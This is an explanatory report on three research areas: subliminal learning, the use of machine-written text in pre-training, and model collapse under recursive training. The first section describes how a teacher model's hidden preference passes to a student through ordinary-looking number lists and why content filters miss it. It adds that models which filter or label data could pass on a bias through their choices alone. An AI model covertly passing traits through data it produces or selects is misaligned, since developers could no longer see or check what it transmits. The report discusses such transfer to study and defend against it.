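At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the update direction that would best help the student copy the extra outputs with the one that would best improve its digit recognition. The two directions agreed slightly on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Removing the shared part of each update reduced accuracy to 10% but left the student just as good at copying the extra outputs, so this small overlap caused the transfer.

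Removing the shared part would be an excellent defence, but it is impractical because developers must already know the trait and have a way to measure it. Kitkana and Arora also tried liminal training, which had worked on small language models. It applies a KL penalty early in training and then relaxes it. Accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%, because the student caught up as the penalty weakened.

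### How robust the effect is in language models

Nief and colleagues found that the effect in open language models depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small adapter. The adapter's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each layer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The best rank differed between animals, and dolphins showed no effect at any rank. When they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared.

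Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw no transfer of preferences when they trained all the weights of three open models. With LoRA, they found the effect in Llama 3.1, but Nief and colleagues did not. The optimiser also seems to matter. Blank and colleagues needed one that adapts the step size for each parameter, such as Adam, although another group reported the effect with plain gradient descent.

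These results weaken the case for a general danger, but "artifact" may be too strong. The digit experiment trained a whole network without LoRA. The most consistent results with language models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method. LoRA is also a very common way to fine-tune models, so an effect limited to LoRA would still concern many developers.

Blank and colleagues also propose a mechanism. A system prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's activations, the values the network computes as it processes text, in a roughly constant direction called a steering vector. Training on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half, but not all,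 of its preference for cats.

The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers added each animal's vector to an untrained model and measured how often the model then named that animal. In Qwen, this frequency had a correlation of 0.75 with how well the preference passed through numbers. Four of the vectors had no effect on the model's answers, and none of those preferences transferred.

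### Why filtering by content fails

The vector for loving cats changes what a model writes about animals and slightly changes which digits it produces. A content filter can remove every mention of cats and still miss the pattern in the digits, because no single number means "cat" and each list looks ordinary.

Suppose a biased teacher chooses the digit 7 at a certain point in 22% of its lists, and an unbiased one does so in 20%. Over 10,000 lists, that is 2,200 sevens instead of 2,000, a gap five times the usual random variation. A person or a language model reading the lists one by one would find nothing wrong, but training adds up the small differences across all of them. A statistical test could detect the gap, but only by comparison with similar lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher, and it wouldn't reveal which trait caused the gap.

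The digit pattern is also specific to the model, which fits the preference's failure to transfer between models. Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector made a model better at predicting numbers from a biased copy of itself. But steering OLMo with its own vector made it worse at predicting numbers from a biased Qwen model. A student with a different base model may learn to imitate the digits without acquiring the preference.

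Rewriting the data is more promising than filtering it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But shuffling would ruin a worked mathematical solution, and a model that paraphrases the data may add its own traits. In another approach that Nief and colleagues mention, the student skips the tokens where a biased teacher and an ordinary model would predict differently. This also removes the effect, but developers need an unbiased model for comparison.

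The simplest precaution is to choose a teacher with a different base model from the student's. DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students had this protection, but R1 did not, because the model that wrote its examples shared its base model. None of these experiments tested R1 for hidden traits, so the shared base is a reason to check for them rather than evidence of a fault.

The precaution doesn't always work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, as in a general fine-tuning set. It also describes logit-linear selection, in which a biased model scores existing preference pairs without writing any text, and a program keeps the pairs that best match the model's bias. Models that filter data or label answers could therefore pass on a bias through their choices alone.

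Developers also have to test the finished student, and the result can depend on the system prompt they use. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's usual prompt. A developer who tested only with the usual prompt would have missed the preference for wolves.

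## Machine-written text in pre-training

DeepSeek's 800,000 fine-tuning examples contain about 4 billion tokens, whereas a pre-training corpus has trillions. Developers now use models to write part of that corpus too, because good web text is limited and repeating it soon stops helping. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 small language models to find out which kinds of machine-written text help and how much to use.

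### Three kinds of synthetic text

The team, mostly at Meta, had Mistral 7B produce three kinds of text from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. For the first, the model rewrote a page as a Wikipedia-style article. For the second, it turned the page into a list of questions and answers.

The model wrote the third kind, textbook-style text, in two steps. Given a page, it first wrote an outline for a ten-chapter textbook on a related subject, aimed at one of four audiences, such as schoolchildren or experts. It then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, often with exercises at the end.

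An invented example shows the difference:

| Text | Example |
|---|---|
| Web page | SALE!! Ridgeway kettle 1.5 L, boils in 4 min, auto shut-off. FREE delivery over £40 |
| Rephrased page | The Ridgeway kettle holds 1.5 litres, boils in four minutes and then switches itself off. Delivery is free on orders over £40. |
| Questions and answers | Question: How long does the Ridgeway kettle take to boil? Answer: Four minutes. |
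| Textbook passage on heating water | Warming a litre of water by 1 °C takes about 4,200 joules. A 3-kilowatt kettle therefore needs just under two minutes to heat a litre from 20 °C to 100 °C. |

The rephrased page and the questions are meant to change only the form. The textbook passage also adds information, since the figure in joules isn't on the shop's page. That figure comes from what the generator (the model that writes the text) learned in its own training, and if it is wrong, the student learns the mistake.

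Rephrasing can also introduce mistakes. One sample that Kang and colleagues published is based on an advertisement for a car part with twice the cooling area of the standard one. In the model's question-and-answer version, the question is about the standard part's cooling area, but the answer, "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", describes the advertised part.

### Scaling laws for mixtures

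For each kind of text, the team trained models on Common Crawl alone, on synthetic text alone, and on mixtures with 33% or 67% synthetic text. The models had between 100 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The team measured quality by the average loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English text, including books, court opinions and scientific papers.

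The researchers then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the run. For models with 1 billion parameters, it is

loss = B ÷ D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens. B, β and E are numbers fitted separately for each mixture. The first term shrinks as the data grows, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Formulas fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. A similar formula for model size, fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters, predicted the loss at 3 billion parameters with an error of 0.30%.

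Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text, and training on textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. Mixtures with web text did better. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text needed 5 to 10 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone.

The speed-up grows with the budget because a small difference in E matters more as the first term shrinks. Suppose B is 1 and β is 0.25, with D in billions of tokens, and E is 2.5 for web text and 2.4 for the mixture:

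| Tokens of web text | Loss | Tokens of the mixture for the same loss | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 3.000 | 7.7 billion | 2.1× |
| 256 billion | 2.750 | 67 billion | 3.8× |
| 4,096 billion | 2.625 | 390 billion | 10.5× |

The speed-up is also sensitive to errors in E. If the mixture's E were 2.45, the last speed-up would be only 3.8. Kang and colleagues extended their curves to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times their longest run, so their forecasts for large budgets are much less certain than the 0.41% error suggests.

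The comparison also favours the mixtures because its web text is unfiltered. Rewriting a messy page removes advertisements and broken sentences, but a quality filter such as FineWeb-Edu's might achieve some of the same gain by dropping the page. The experiment did not include filtered web text.

The speed-up doesn't count the computation needed to write the synthetic text either. A model uses roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on. If a 7-billion-parameter generator reads a page and writes a version of equal length, each new token takes about 28 billion operations. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on a token takes 6 billion. If a third of the training text is synthetic, the total is about 15 billion operations per training token instead of 6 billion, so training on a fifth as many tokens only halves the computation.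 The extra computation would be relatively minor if the model being trained had 70 billion parameters, or if many models trained on the same text.

### How much synthetic text to use

To find the best share of synthetic text, Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models, using ten shares from 0% to 100%. The best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30% at every scale they tried. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs to about 30% in the largest. The 30% is approximate because they tested no shares between 20% and 50% in this search.

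Textbook-style text was harder to use well. In small runs, the best share of it was often below 5%. With 1-billion-parameter models, a mixture with 33% textbook text began to outperform plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with 67% remained worse.

With more data, a mixture containing 67% rephrased text became slightly better than one containing 33%, but with larger models it became slightly worse. The advantage of a 33% textbook mixture over web text also seemed to shrink as models grew. The team concludes that synthetic text may be less useful for large models than for small ones trained on a lot of data, but its largest model had 3 billion parameters, and its forecast extends to 400 billion.

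The researchers also investigated why mixing helps. Their synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than Common Crawl, and test words that were rare in the training data raised the loss. This explains why some web text should stay in the mixture. But Common Crawl alone wasn't the best training data, even though its words matched the test texts most closely, so similarity to the test texts can't explain the benefit of the synthetic text.

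Under a formula that combines model size and data, every mixture had a lower final loss than web text alone, and the mixture with one third Wikipedia-style text had the lowest. The paper contradicts itself on pure question-and-answer text, which it describes both as an exception and as slightly better than web text. These results are evidence against the prediction that any synthetic text does lasting harm, at least for a single round in which the generator did not learn from earlier rounds of the experiment.

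Textbook-style text made this approach popular, so the textbook results may look surprising. Microsoft's phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. Later phi models brought back selected web pages. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of phi-4 argued in 2024 that synthetic text helps reasoning most when the training budget is large and more web text adds little. The developers also acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts. The phi results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues, because the phi models did well on benchmarks, while Kang and colleagues used a small generator and measured how well a model predicts ordinary text.

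### Rephrasing compared with repetition

A developer who has run out of good pages can repeat them or have a model rewrite them. Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondWeb*, compared these options at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. In the following runs, half of the tokens came from good web pages and the other half varied. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks:

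| The other 10 billion tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same good pages again | 45.5% |
| Ordinary web pages | 45.6% |
| Summaries of the good pages | About 47% |
| Cosmopedia (textbooks, blog posts and stories by a larger model) | About 47% |
| Ordinary web pages, rephrased | 48.6% |
| The good pages, rephrased | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb's own set of varied rewrites | 50.4% |

Rephrasing the good pages raised accuracy by 3.7 points compared with repeating them. Rephrasing also beat using 20 billion tokens of unrepeated web text, which gave 46.2% accuracy. Adding rephrasings of the same good pages worked slightly better than adding rephrasings of new but ordinary pages, so the source's quality mattered more than its novelty.

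Simple summaries did about as well as Cosmopedia, which was written by a much larger model. BeyondWeb suggests that both work partly because they put more information in each token. Having a model continue existing pages gave 46.2%, no better than more web text.

In BeyondWeb's main experiment, 40% of the training text was synthetic and 60% came from RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web collection. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of this mixture scored 63.7%, compared with 56.6% for RedPajama alone. It passed RedPajama's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, 7.7 times as fast. Part of this gain comes from the source pages, which the team took from a different and better-filtered web collection. A fairer comparison is with the synthetic text in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset, which was also made by rephrasing selected pages. The model trained on that text scored 61.1%,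 and BeyondWeb passed that score 2.7 times as fast.

The variety of rewrites mattered more in longer training runs. Text made only of questions and answers helped early on, but its advantage levelled off. BeyondWeb's lead over RedPajama kept growing, even when a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The lead was about 7 points at all three model sizes, up to 8 billion parameters. That doesn't fit Kang and colleagues' forecast that larger models would benefit less, although the BeyondWeb team measured benchmark accuracy and trained its smallest model for longer than the others.

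### A generator without a stronger teacher

The generators in these experiments were trained on far more text than the students, so some of the gain may come from knowledge the generator adds to its rewrites. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, avoided this by training the generator on the same corpus as the student.

Their method has three steps:

1. A program finds pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as a research paper and code that implements it.
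2. A model already trained on the corpus learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. That model writes a new document for each of many documents drawn from the corpus, and a fresh model trains on the old and new text together.

The only outside help was a small model that measured how similar documents were. The researchers, at Apple and Stanford University, limited themselves to 10 billion tokens of real text and a training run of 200 billion tokens. The baseline model went through the real text 20 times. The model trained with the new method saw 75 billion synthetic tokens once each, which made up 37.5% of the run, and went through the real text 12.5 times. A third model trained on 200 billion tokens of unrepeated real text, to show what unlimited data would achieve.

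| Training text | Average accuracy on six question-answering tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, repeated | 47.7% |
| The same real tokens plus 75 billion synthetic ones | 50.0% |
| 200 billion unrepeated real tokens | 53.2% |

The synthetic text provided 42% of the gain that more real text would have given. In a run five times as large, with 50 billion real tokens, it provided 48%. Synthetic text was only 12.5% of the training data in the larger run, and real text made up most of the data in both experiments.

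Repetition loses much of its value well before a text has been repeated 20 times, so part of the gain may come from repeating the real text less. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to train the generator and write the synthetic documents. Still, it shows that a model can gain from synthetic text without learning from a more capable model. Yang and colleagues suggest that the generator has to infer what related documents have in common, which ordinary training on one document at a time doesn't teach.

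This method is much less faithful to the source than rephrasing. The writer of a page about San Diego coffee houses complained that one café didn't know how to make a good espresso, but a synthetic page based on it called that café's baristas "amazing". An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The student's benchmark scores improved anyway, so they are a poor guide to the text's accuracy.

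### A stronger generator or a better format

Several of these experiments help separate what the generator knows from how the text is written:

| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *BeyondWeb*, no generator | Share of conversational web pages, from 4% to 50% | Accuracy rose by 0.9 points |
| *BeyondWeb*, same good pages | Rephrasing instead of repetition | Accuracy rose by 3.7 points |
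| *BeyondWeb*, same prompt | Four generators from different developers | Accuracy between 48.9% and 49.9% |
| *BeyondWeb*, Llama generators | 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters | 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% |
| Kang and colleagues, same pages and prompts | 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters | 8 billion beat 3 billion; 70 billion was no better than 8 billion |
| Yang and colleagues | Synthetic text without a stronger generator | Accuracy rose by 2.3 points |

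The first experiment best isolates the effect of format, because people wrote all the text. The gain was small, which suggests that conversational style alone can't explain most of the benefit of rephrasing.

A generator needs a certain level of skill to rephrase text well, but more skill adds little. OLMo 2, the weakest of the four generators on standard benchmarks, produced the best training text. With Wikipedia-style rewrites, the 70-billion-parameter Llama produced worse training text than the 8-billion-parameter one. If most of the gain came from copying a stronger model's knowledge, the stronger generators should have done better. But all the generators had learned from much more text than their students, so these tests can't rule out that some knowledge passed to the students.

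The same conclusion may not hold for textbook-style text, where the generator supplies the facts. None of these experiments varied the generator's size for that kind of text. Kang and colleagues also tested generators only with 1-billion-parameter students trained on 5 billion tokens, which may be too little training for the students to benefit from subtler differences.

### A fully synthetic recipe

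*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Pleias and several European universities, goes further and trains models on synthetic text alone. Its corpus, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, along with exercises in arithmetic, editing and creative writing. Because the corpus includes instructions and worked answers, the models go through a single training stage, with no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

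The corpus still draws on human writing. Its facts come from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 3,700 Wikibooks pages (mainly recipes) and 130 other documents. These sources contain about 80 million tokens, and the corpus has roughly a thousand times as many. Some exercises include up to ten passages retrieved from the articles, so some Wikipedia text apparently reaches the model unchanged.

Human knowledge also reaches the student through the generators. The team fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to write questions and answers, and used Qwen3 for arithmetic. The examples for this fine-tuning came from 81,264 requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. All of these models had learned from human text, so the facts and language in the "fully synthetic" text that the student reads still come from people.

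To test the corpus, the team trained three models with 600 million parameters, the same architecture and the same number of steps. Two of them trained on natural text and then received a short round of fine-tuning, because they couldn't give valid multiple-choice answers without it:

| Training text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times | 26.1% | 10.2% |
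| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |

The lead is large, but the models trained on natural text scored close to chance on four-option questions. Their fine-tuning used about 100 million tokens without written reasoning, whereas SYNTH contains billions of tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, including multiple-choice questions. The model trained on SYNTH also had indirect help from Gemini and Gemma, which the other two did not, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the format from that of stronger teachers. A better test would be to train a model on web text and then fine-tune it on a large part of SYNTH, or to mix the two from the start.

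In one experiment, the team isolated part of the format by removing the written reasoning from SYNTH. The multiple-choice average hardly changed, at 41.8%, but the open-ended average fell to 22.0%. Each version was trained only once, so the small multiple-choice difference could be chance.

The same 600-million-parameter model came within 4.7 points of Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on open-ended ones. It had trained on 158 billion tokens, and Qwen3-0.6B on about 36 trillion. The reduction in computation is smaller than the reduction in tokens. Training took 843 GPU-hours, and the model's share of the computation for writing the corpus added 1,536, for a total of 2,379. The Wikipedia model took about 945. These figures exclude the requests to Gemini and the original training of the generators.

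The team also tested how far the models' knowledge extends beyond the source articles. It questioned its largest model on 500 subjects from the source articles and 600 from other Wikipedia articles. This model has 13 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion at a time. A judge checked each statement in the answers against the article. Precision is the number of statements the article supported, divided by the number it either supported or contradicted, counting only questions the model tried to answer.

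| Model and subjects | Declined to answer | Precision when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH model, source articles | 20% | 82% |
| SYNTH model, other articles | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE, same source articles | 1% | 83% |
| OLMoE, same other articles | 7% | 81% |

OLMoE is an open model trained mainly on web text, with a similar active size to the SYNTH model. The SYNTH model often identified subjects it lacked knowledge of, which its developers had encouraged by making a fifth of the training questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer. But it had much less knowledge than OLMoE outside its sources, and it was wrong more often when it did answer. *It's All Training* acknowledges that the source articles limit the models' knowledge, and suggests mixing in natural text as future work.

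The recipe is a plausible way to build small models with a well-defined range of knowledge. The experiments don't test it on large general-purpose models, which need far more facts than 58,698 articles contain. SYNTH also doesn't yet cover code generation or long tasks for agents.

### What developers disclose

Many developers report using rephrased text, but few report what share of their training data it makes up. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers said they used rephrasing substantially or saw meaningful gains from it, but gives no percentages. *It's All Training* adds more recent releases from MiniMax, NVIDIA and Arcee AI, also without percentages.

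Other published figures are easy to mistake for the share of machine-written text in a model's training data. Nemotron-CC's high-quality synthetic part has 1.5 trillion tokens, but it is a public dataset, and a developer can use any amount of it. DatologyAI reports that it used BeyondWeb in preparing the 7 trillion training tokens for Arcee's AFM-4.5B. BeyondWeb was only one part of that process, so the machine-written share can't be calculated from the total.

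A single percentage would also depend on what counts as synthetic text. A developer could count only text generated from scratch, or include rephrased pages, translations and the reasoning examples added near the end of pre-training. The shares of 30% to 40% in these experiments come from research models with known mixtures, so they can't be used to estimate the share in a commercial model. Outsiders can count the synthetic text only when developers release the corpus, as the Olmo team did.

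## Model collapse: the 2024 experiment on repeated training

In most experiments with machine-written pre-training text, one model generates the text, a second is trained on it, and the process stops there. If the second model then generates text for a third, and so on, each model can inherit the mistakes of the one before and add its own. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested such a chain in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), and they call the decline they found model collapse. They are concerned about the web because, as language models write more of it, developers who collect web pages will train new models on the output of old ones.

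### A chain of fine-tuned models

The team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered the model's perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34.

This model then generated the training data for its successor. The team cut the original articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. A model that made no errors would have reproduced the articles. The team fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. The published charts show nine successors in each of five runs.

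In one arm of the experiment, the successor models trained for five epochs without any of the original data. In the other, they trained for ten epochs, and each generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data.

Without original data, the models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These figures must be the size of the increase, because the first model already scored 34, so the later models scored about 54 to 62. The charts in an earlier version of the paper, *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), fit this reading, with a scale that runs up to 60. The team reports only minor degradation with 10% of the original data, and the scale on that chart stops at 42. These models also trained for twice as many epochs, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the real data helped.

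Even the models trained without original data did much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning, so they still learned something about encyclopedia text. The design may have softened the decline, because every generation continued blocks of the original articles, which kept some human text in the process. The team also based later generations on the model that did best on real validation text, and they note that collapse could be more pronounced in practice.

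These results all come from fine-tuning a very small model, not pre-training a current one. Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily show the same effect in larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. The *Nature* paper therefore contains no direct evidence about pre-training a language model on earlier models' output.

### What the later models wrote

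The paper shows how several generations of the model continued a passage about medieval church towers. The first model, trained on real articles, produced text that stayed on the subject but was contradictory, dating an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The next model's text referred to St. Peter's Basilica "in Rome or St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires". By generation 5, the text had become a list of languages. In the generation 9 text, architecture was described as home to some of the world's largest populations of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

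Repetition of this kind is common in generated text, so the team tested whether it was the whole problem by penalising the models for repeating themselves. The models then chose less suitable words, their successors did even worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to measure how predictable each later generation's text was. More and more of the text was highly predictable, but the later models also developed errors of their own and produced a growing amount of text that the first model would almost never have produced.

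### Three sources of error

The *Nature* paper names three sources of error that can build up over generations:

- **Finite samples.** A dataset is a limited sample of what a model could write, and some rare things will be missing by chance. Shumailov and colleagues consider this the main source of error. It disappears as the sample becomes infinitely large.
- **Limited model capacity.** A model may be too simple to represent its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks gives a high probability to the empty space between them.
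- **Imperfect optimisation.** The training algorithm or the objective may favour the wrong solution, even with unlimited data and a model that could represent it perfectly.

If the other two errors are absent, limited capacity causes error only once. After the first model has replaced the two peaks with one bell curve, the next model can fit that curve exactly. Sampling, however, adds new error in every generation. The errors may also partly cancel each other out, so a more powerful model can make collapse either slower or faster.

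Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. Average scores may barely change, because rare cases contribute little to an average. In late collapse, the model's output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. *The Curse of Recursion* describes the results for fine-tuned language models as "only early signs" of collapse. Other researchers use the term "model collapse" differently, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

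### Why the variance shrinks

The effect of finite samples is easiest to see with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose the real data has mean μ and variance σ², and a "model" consists only of an estimated mean and variance. We draw n values from the real data, fit a model to them, draw n new values from that model, fit the next model to those, and repeat.

Maximum likelihood chooses the mean and variance that make the observed values most probable. The estimated mean is the sample average, m, and the estimated variance, s², is the average squared distance from m. These distances are a little too small, because m lies in the middle of the sample rather than at the true mean. The exact relation is

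average of (x − μ)² = s² + (m − μ)²

The left side has an expected value of σ². The sample average misses the true mean by an amount whose expected square is σ²/n. Therefore

expected s² = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

The next generation starts from s² and loses the same fraction again, so after k generations

expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k

With 100 samples, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average:

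| Generations | Variance left with 100 samples | Variance left with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |

A typical run keeps less variance than this average. With 100 samples, about half of runs keep less than 13% of the original variance after 100 generations, while a few keep much more and raise the average.

Statisticians usually divide by n − 1 instead of n when estimating variance, which keeps the expected variance constant across generations. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the model still collapses, with its variance shrinking to zero in the long run. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall leave only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. The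 mean also drifts, because each generation starts from the previous one's estimate and nothing corrects the accumulated error.

### Why a rare item never returns

Words and facts are separate items, so a count is a better model for them than a bell curve. Imagine a record of 100 birds: 60 sparrows, 39 robins and one kingfisher. A model that copies these frequencies gives the kingfisher a probability of 1%. If it generates 100 new sightings, the chance that none is a kingfisher is

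0.99^100 = 0.37

In that case, the next model assigns kingfishers a probability of zero, so neither it nor any later model will ever generate one. If the kingfisher instead appears twice, its probability rises to 2%, but the next generation still has a 13% chance of missing it. Because a lost species never returns, only one will be left if the process continues long enough, most likely the sparrow.

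Suresh and colleagues calculated how long an item survives. In a large corpus,

chance of survival ≈ 1 − exp(−occurrences in the original × g)

where g is 1 for the first generation and becomes 1 − exp(−g) with each further one. It falls to 0.17 by the tenth generation and 0.02 by the hundredth, which gives these chances:

| Occurrences in the original corpus | Still present after 10 generations | Still present after 100 generations |
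|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

They also tested their formulas on simple models that predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. These models learned from WikiText-2 and produced a million tokens per generation. The number of surviving items stayed close to the formulas' predictions.

Rare items can therefore vanish within a few generations, while complete collapse takes far longer. For both the bell curve and the counts, the time to complete collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) concludes that, if we take the counting model at face value, complete collapse poses "virtually no present threat", because real training sets are so large.

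Neural networks also differ from the counting model in that they give every token at least a tiny probability, so a missing word can come back. In the *Nature* experiment, each successor started from a pre-trained model whose earlier training had covered many words absent from the new data. Sampling error alone is therefore a weak explanation for the quick decline that Shumailov and colleagues saw over nine generations.

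### Image models and the choice of samples

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) also studied repeated training, using image models, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, a name based on mad cow disease. Unlike in the language-model experiment, they trained each generation from scratch. One series of models generated faces, starting with 70,000 photographs, and another generated handwritten digits, starting with 60,000 examples.

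They compared three loops, which differ in the real data available to each generation:

| Loop | Training data after the first generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only generated images | Quality and variety fell |
| Synthetic augmentation | Generated images and a fixed set of real ones | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | Generated images and new real ones each time | No continuing decline, given enough new images |

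These results are for models that sampled without favouring any kind of image. In the fully synthetic loop, a faint cross-hatched pattern in the first model's faces became stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. In the augmentation loop, the face models trained on all the original photographs and a growing pool of generated images, but still got slowly worse.

People usually prefer good-looking images, so they set their models to produce more typical ones. Alemohammad and colleagues call this sampling bias. It kept the digits legible over the generations but made their variety disappear even faster. For a bell curve, the bias multiplies the variance by a number λ below 1 each generation. With λ = 0.8, about 11% of the variance (0.8^10) is left after ten generations, whereas sampling error with 100 samples would leave about 90%.

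This may help explain the quick decline in the *Nature* experiment. The language models generated their text by beam search, although Alemohammad and colleagues describe the experiments of Shumailov's team as free of sampling bias. Beam search keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and ends with one of the most probable texts, so it leaves out rare wording even when the model has learned it. The *Nature* paper doesn't compare beam search with ordinary random sampling, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from beam search.

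In the fresh data loop, the models settled at a level of quality that depended on the amounts of real and generated data and on the sampling bias, but not on how good the first model was. In simulations with bell curves, a modest amount of generated data could help, because it carried information from real samples that earlier generations had seen. Too much was harmful, and the safe amount was smaller when the sampling bias was stronger.

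### Declining variety in text

A model can keep writing acceptable sentences while its output becomes less varied. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured this with OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family as OPT-125m. They fine-tuned six generations on each of three tasks. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the base model, and every generation after the first trained only on the previous one's output.

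One of their measures is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct in a fixed amount of text. A text that keeps reusing the same phrases gets a low score:

| Task | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1% | 68.5% | 49.2% |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0% | 48.3% | 29.5% |
| Stories | 70.6% | 44.2% | 38.6% |

The first model trained on human text, so repeated training caused only the difference between the last two columns. That difference is 5.6 of the 32 points lost for stories and 19.3 of the 31.9 points lost for news summaries.

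Guo and colleagues conclude that creative tasks suffer most. Their sentence-structure score for stories fell by more than half between the first and sixth models, which supports this conclusion, but the variety of three-word sequences fell least in stories after the first model. Different sampling settings may explain why. For news summaries, the models chose only among the most probable tokens that together made up 10% of the probability, often a single token, compared with 90% for stories. The task with the strongest sampling bias lost the most variety through repeated training, as the image experiments would suggest.

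The variety of meanings hardly changed in any task, but the sentences fitted together less well. Repeated training can also exaggerate a common habit. Real abstracts in computational linguistics often end with a link to the code or data, and after a few generations the models added one invented link after another to theirs.

Guo and colleagues also tried two remedies on the story task. They made about a fifth of each training set human stories that had not been used to train earlier generations, but this slowed the decline only slightly. In a separate test, they used a classifier to remove the 20% of generated stories with the least acceptable grammar. Variety then fell faster, probably because the classifier scored ordinary sentences higher.

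### The assumption that new data replaces old

These experiments show that a chain of models can lose quality or variety when each one learns mainly from its predecessor's output. The effect appears in simple statistical models, image generators and small language models, so it isn't specific to one architecture. The language-model results come from fine-tuning models with 125 and 350 million parameters, and they don't measure how fast a large model would decline in pre-training.

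The most important assumption is that each generation's data replaces the last. The kingfisher disappears for good only because the 100 real sightings are discarded; if they stayed in the training data, every later model would see at least one kingfisher. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* criticises earlier studies for this assumption and reports that language models avoided collapse when new data was added to the old.

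Training entirely on synthetic data does not have to start such a chain. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that a model trained only on another model's output can avoid collapse as long as that output traces back only to stable sources. A single round of rephrasing web pages is closer to this case than to the *Nature* experiment.

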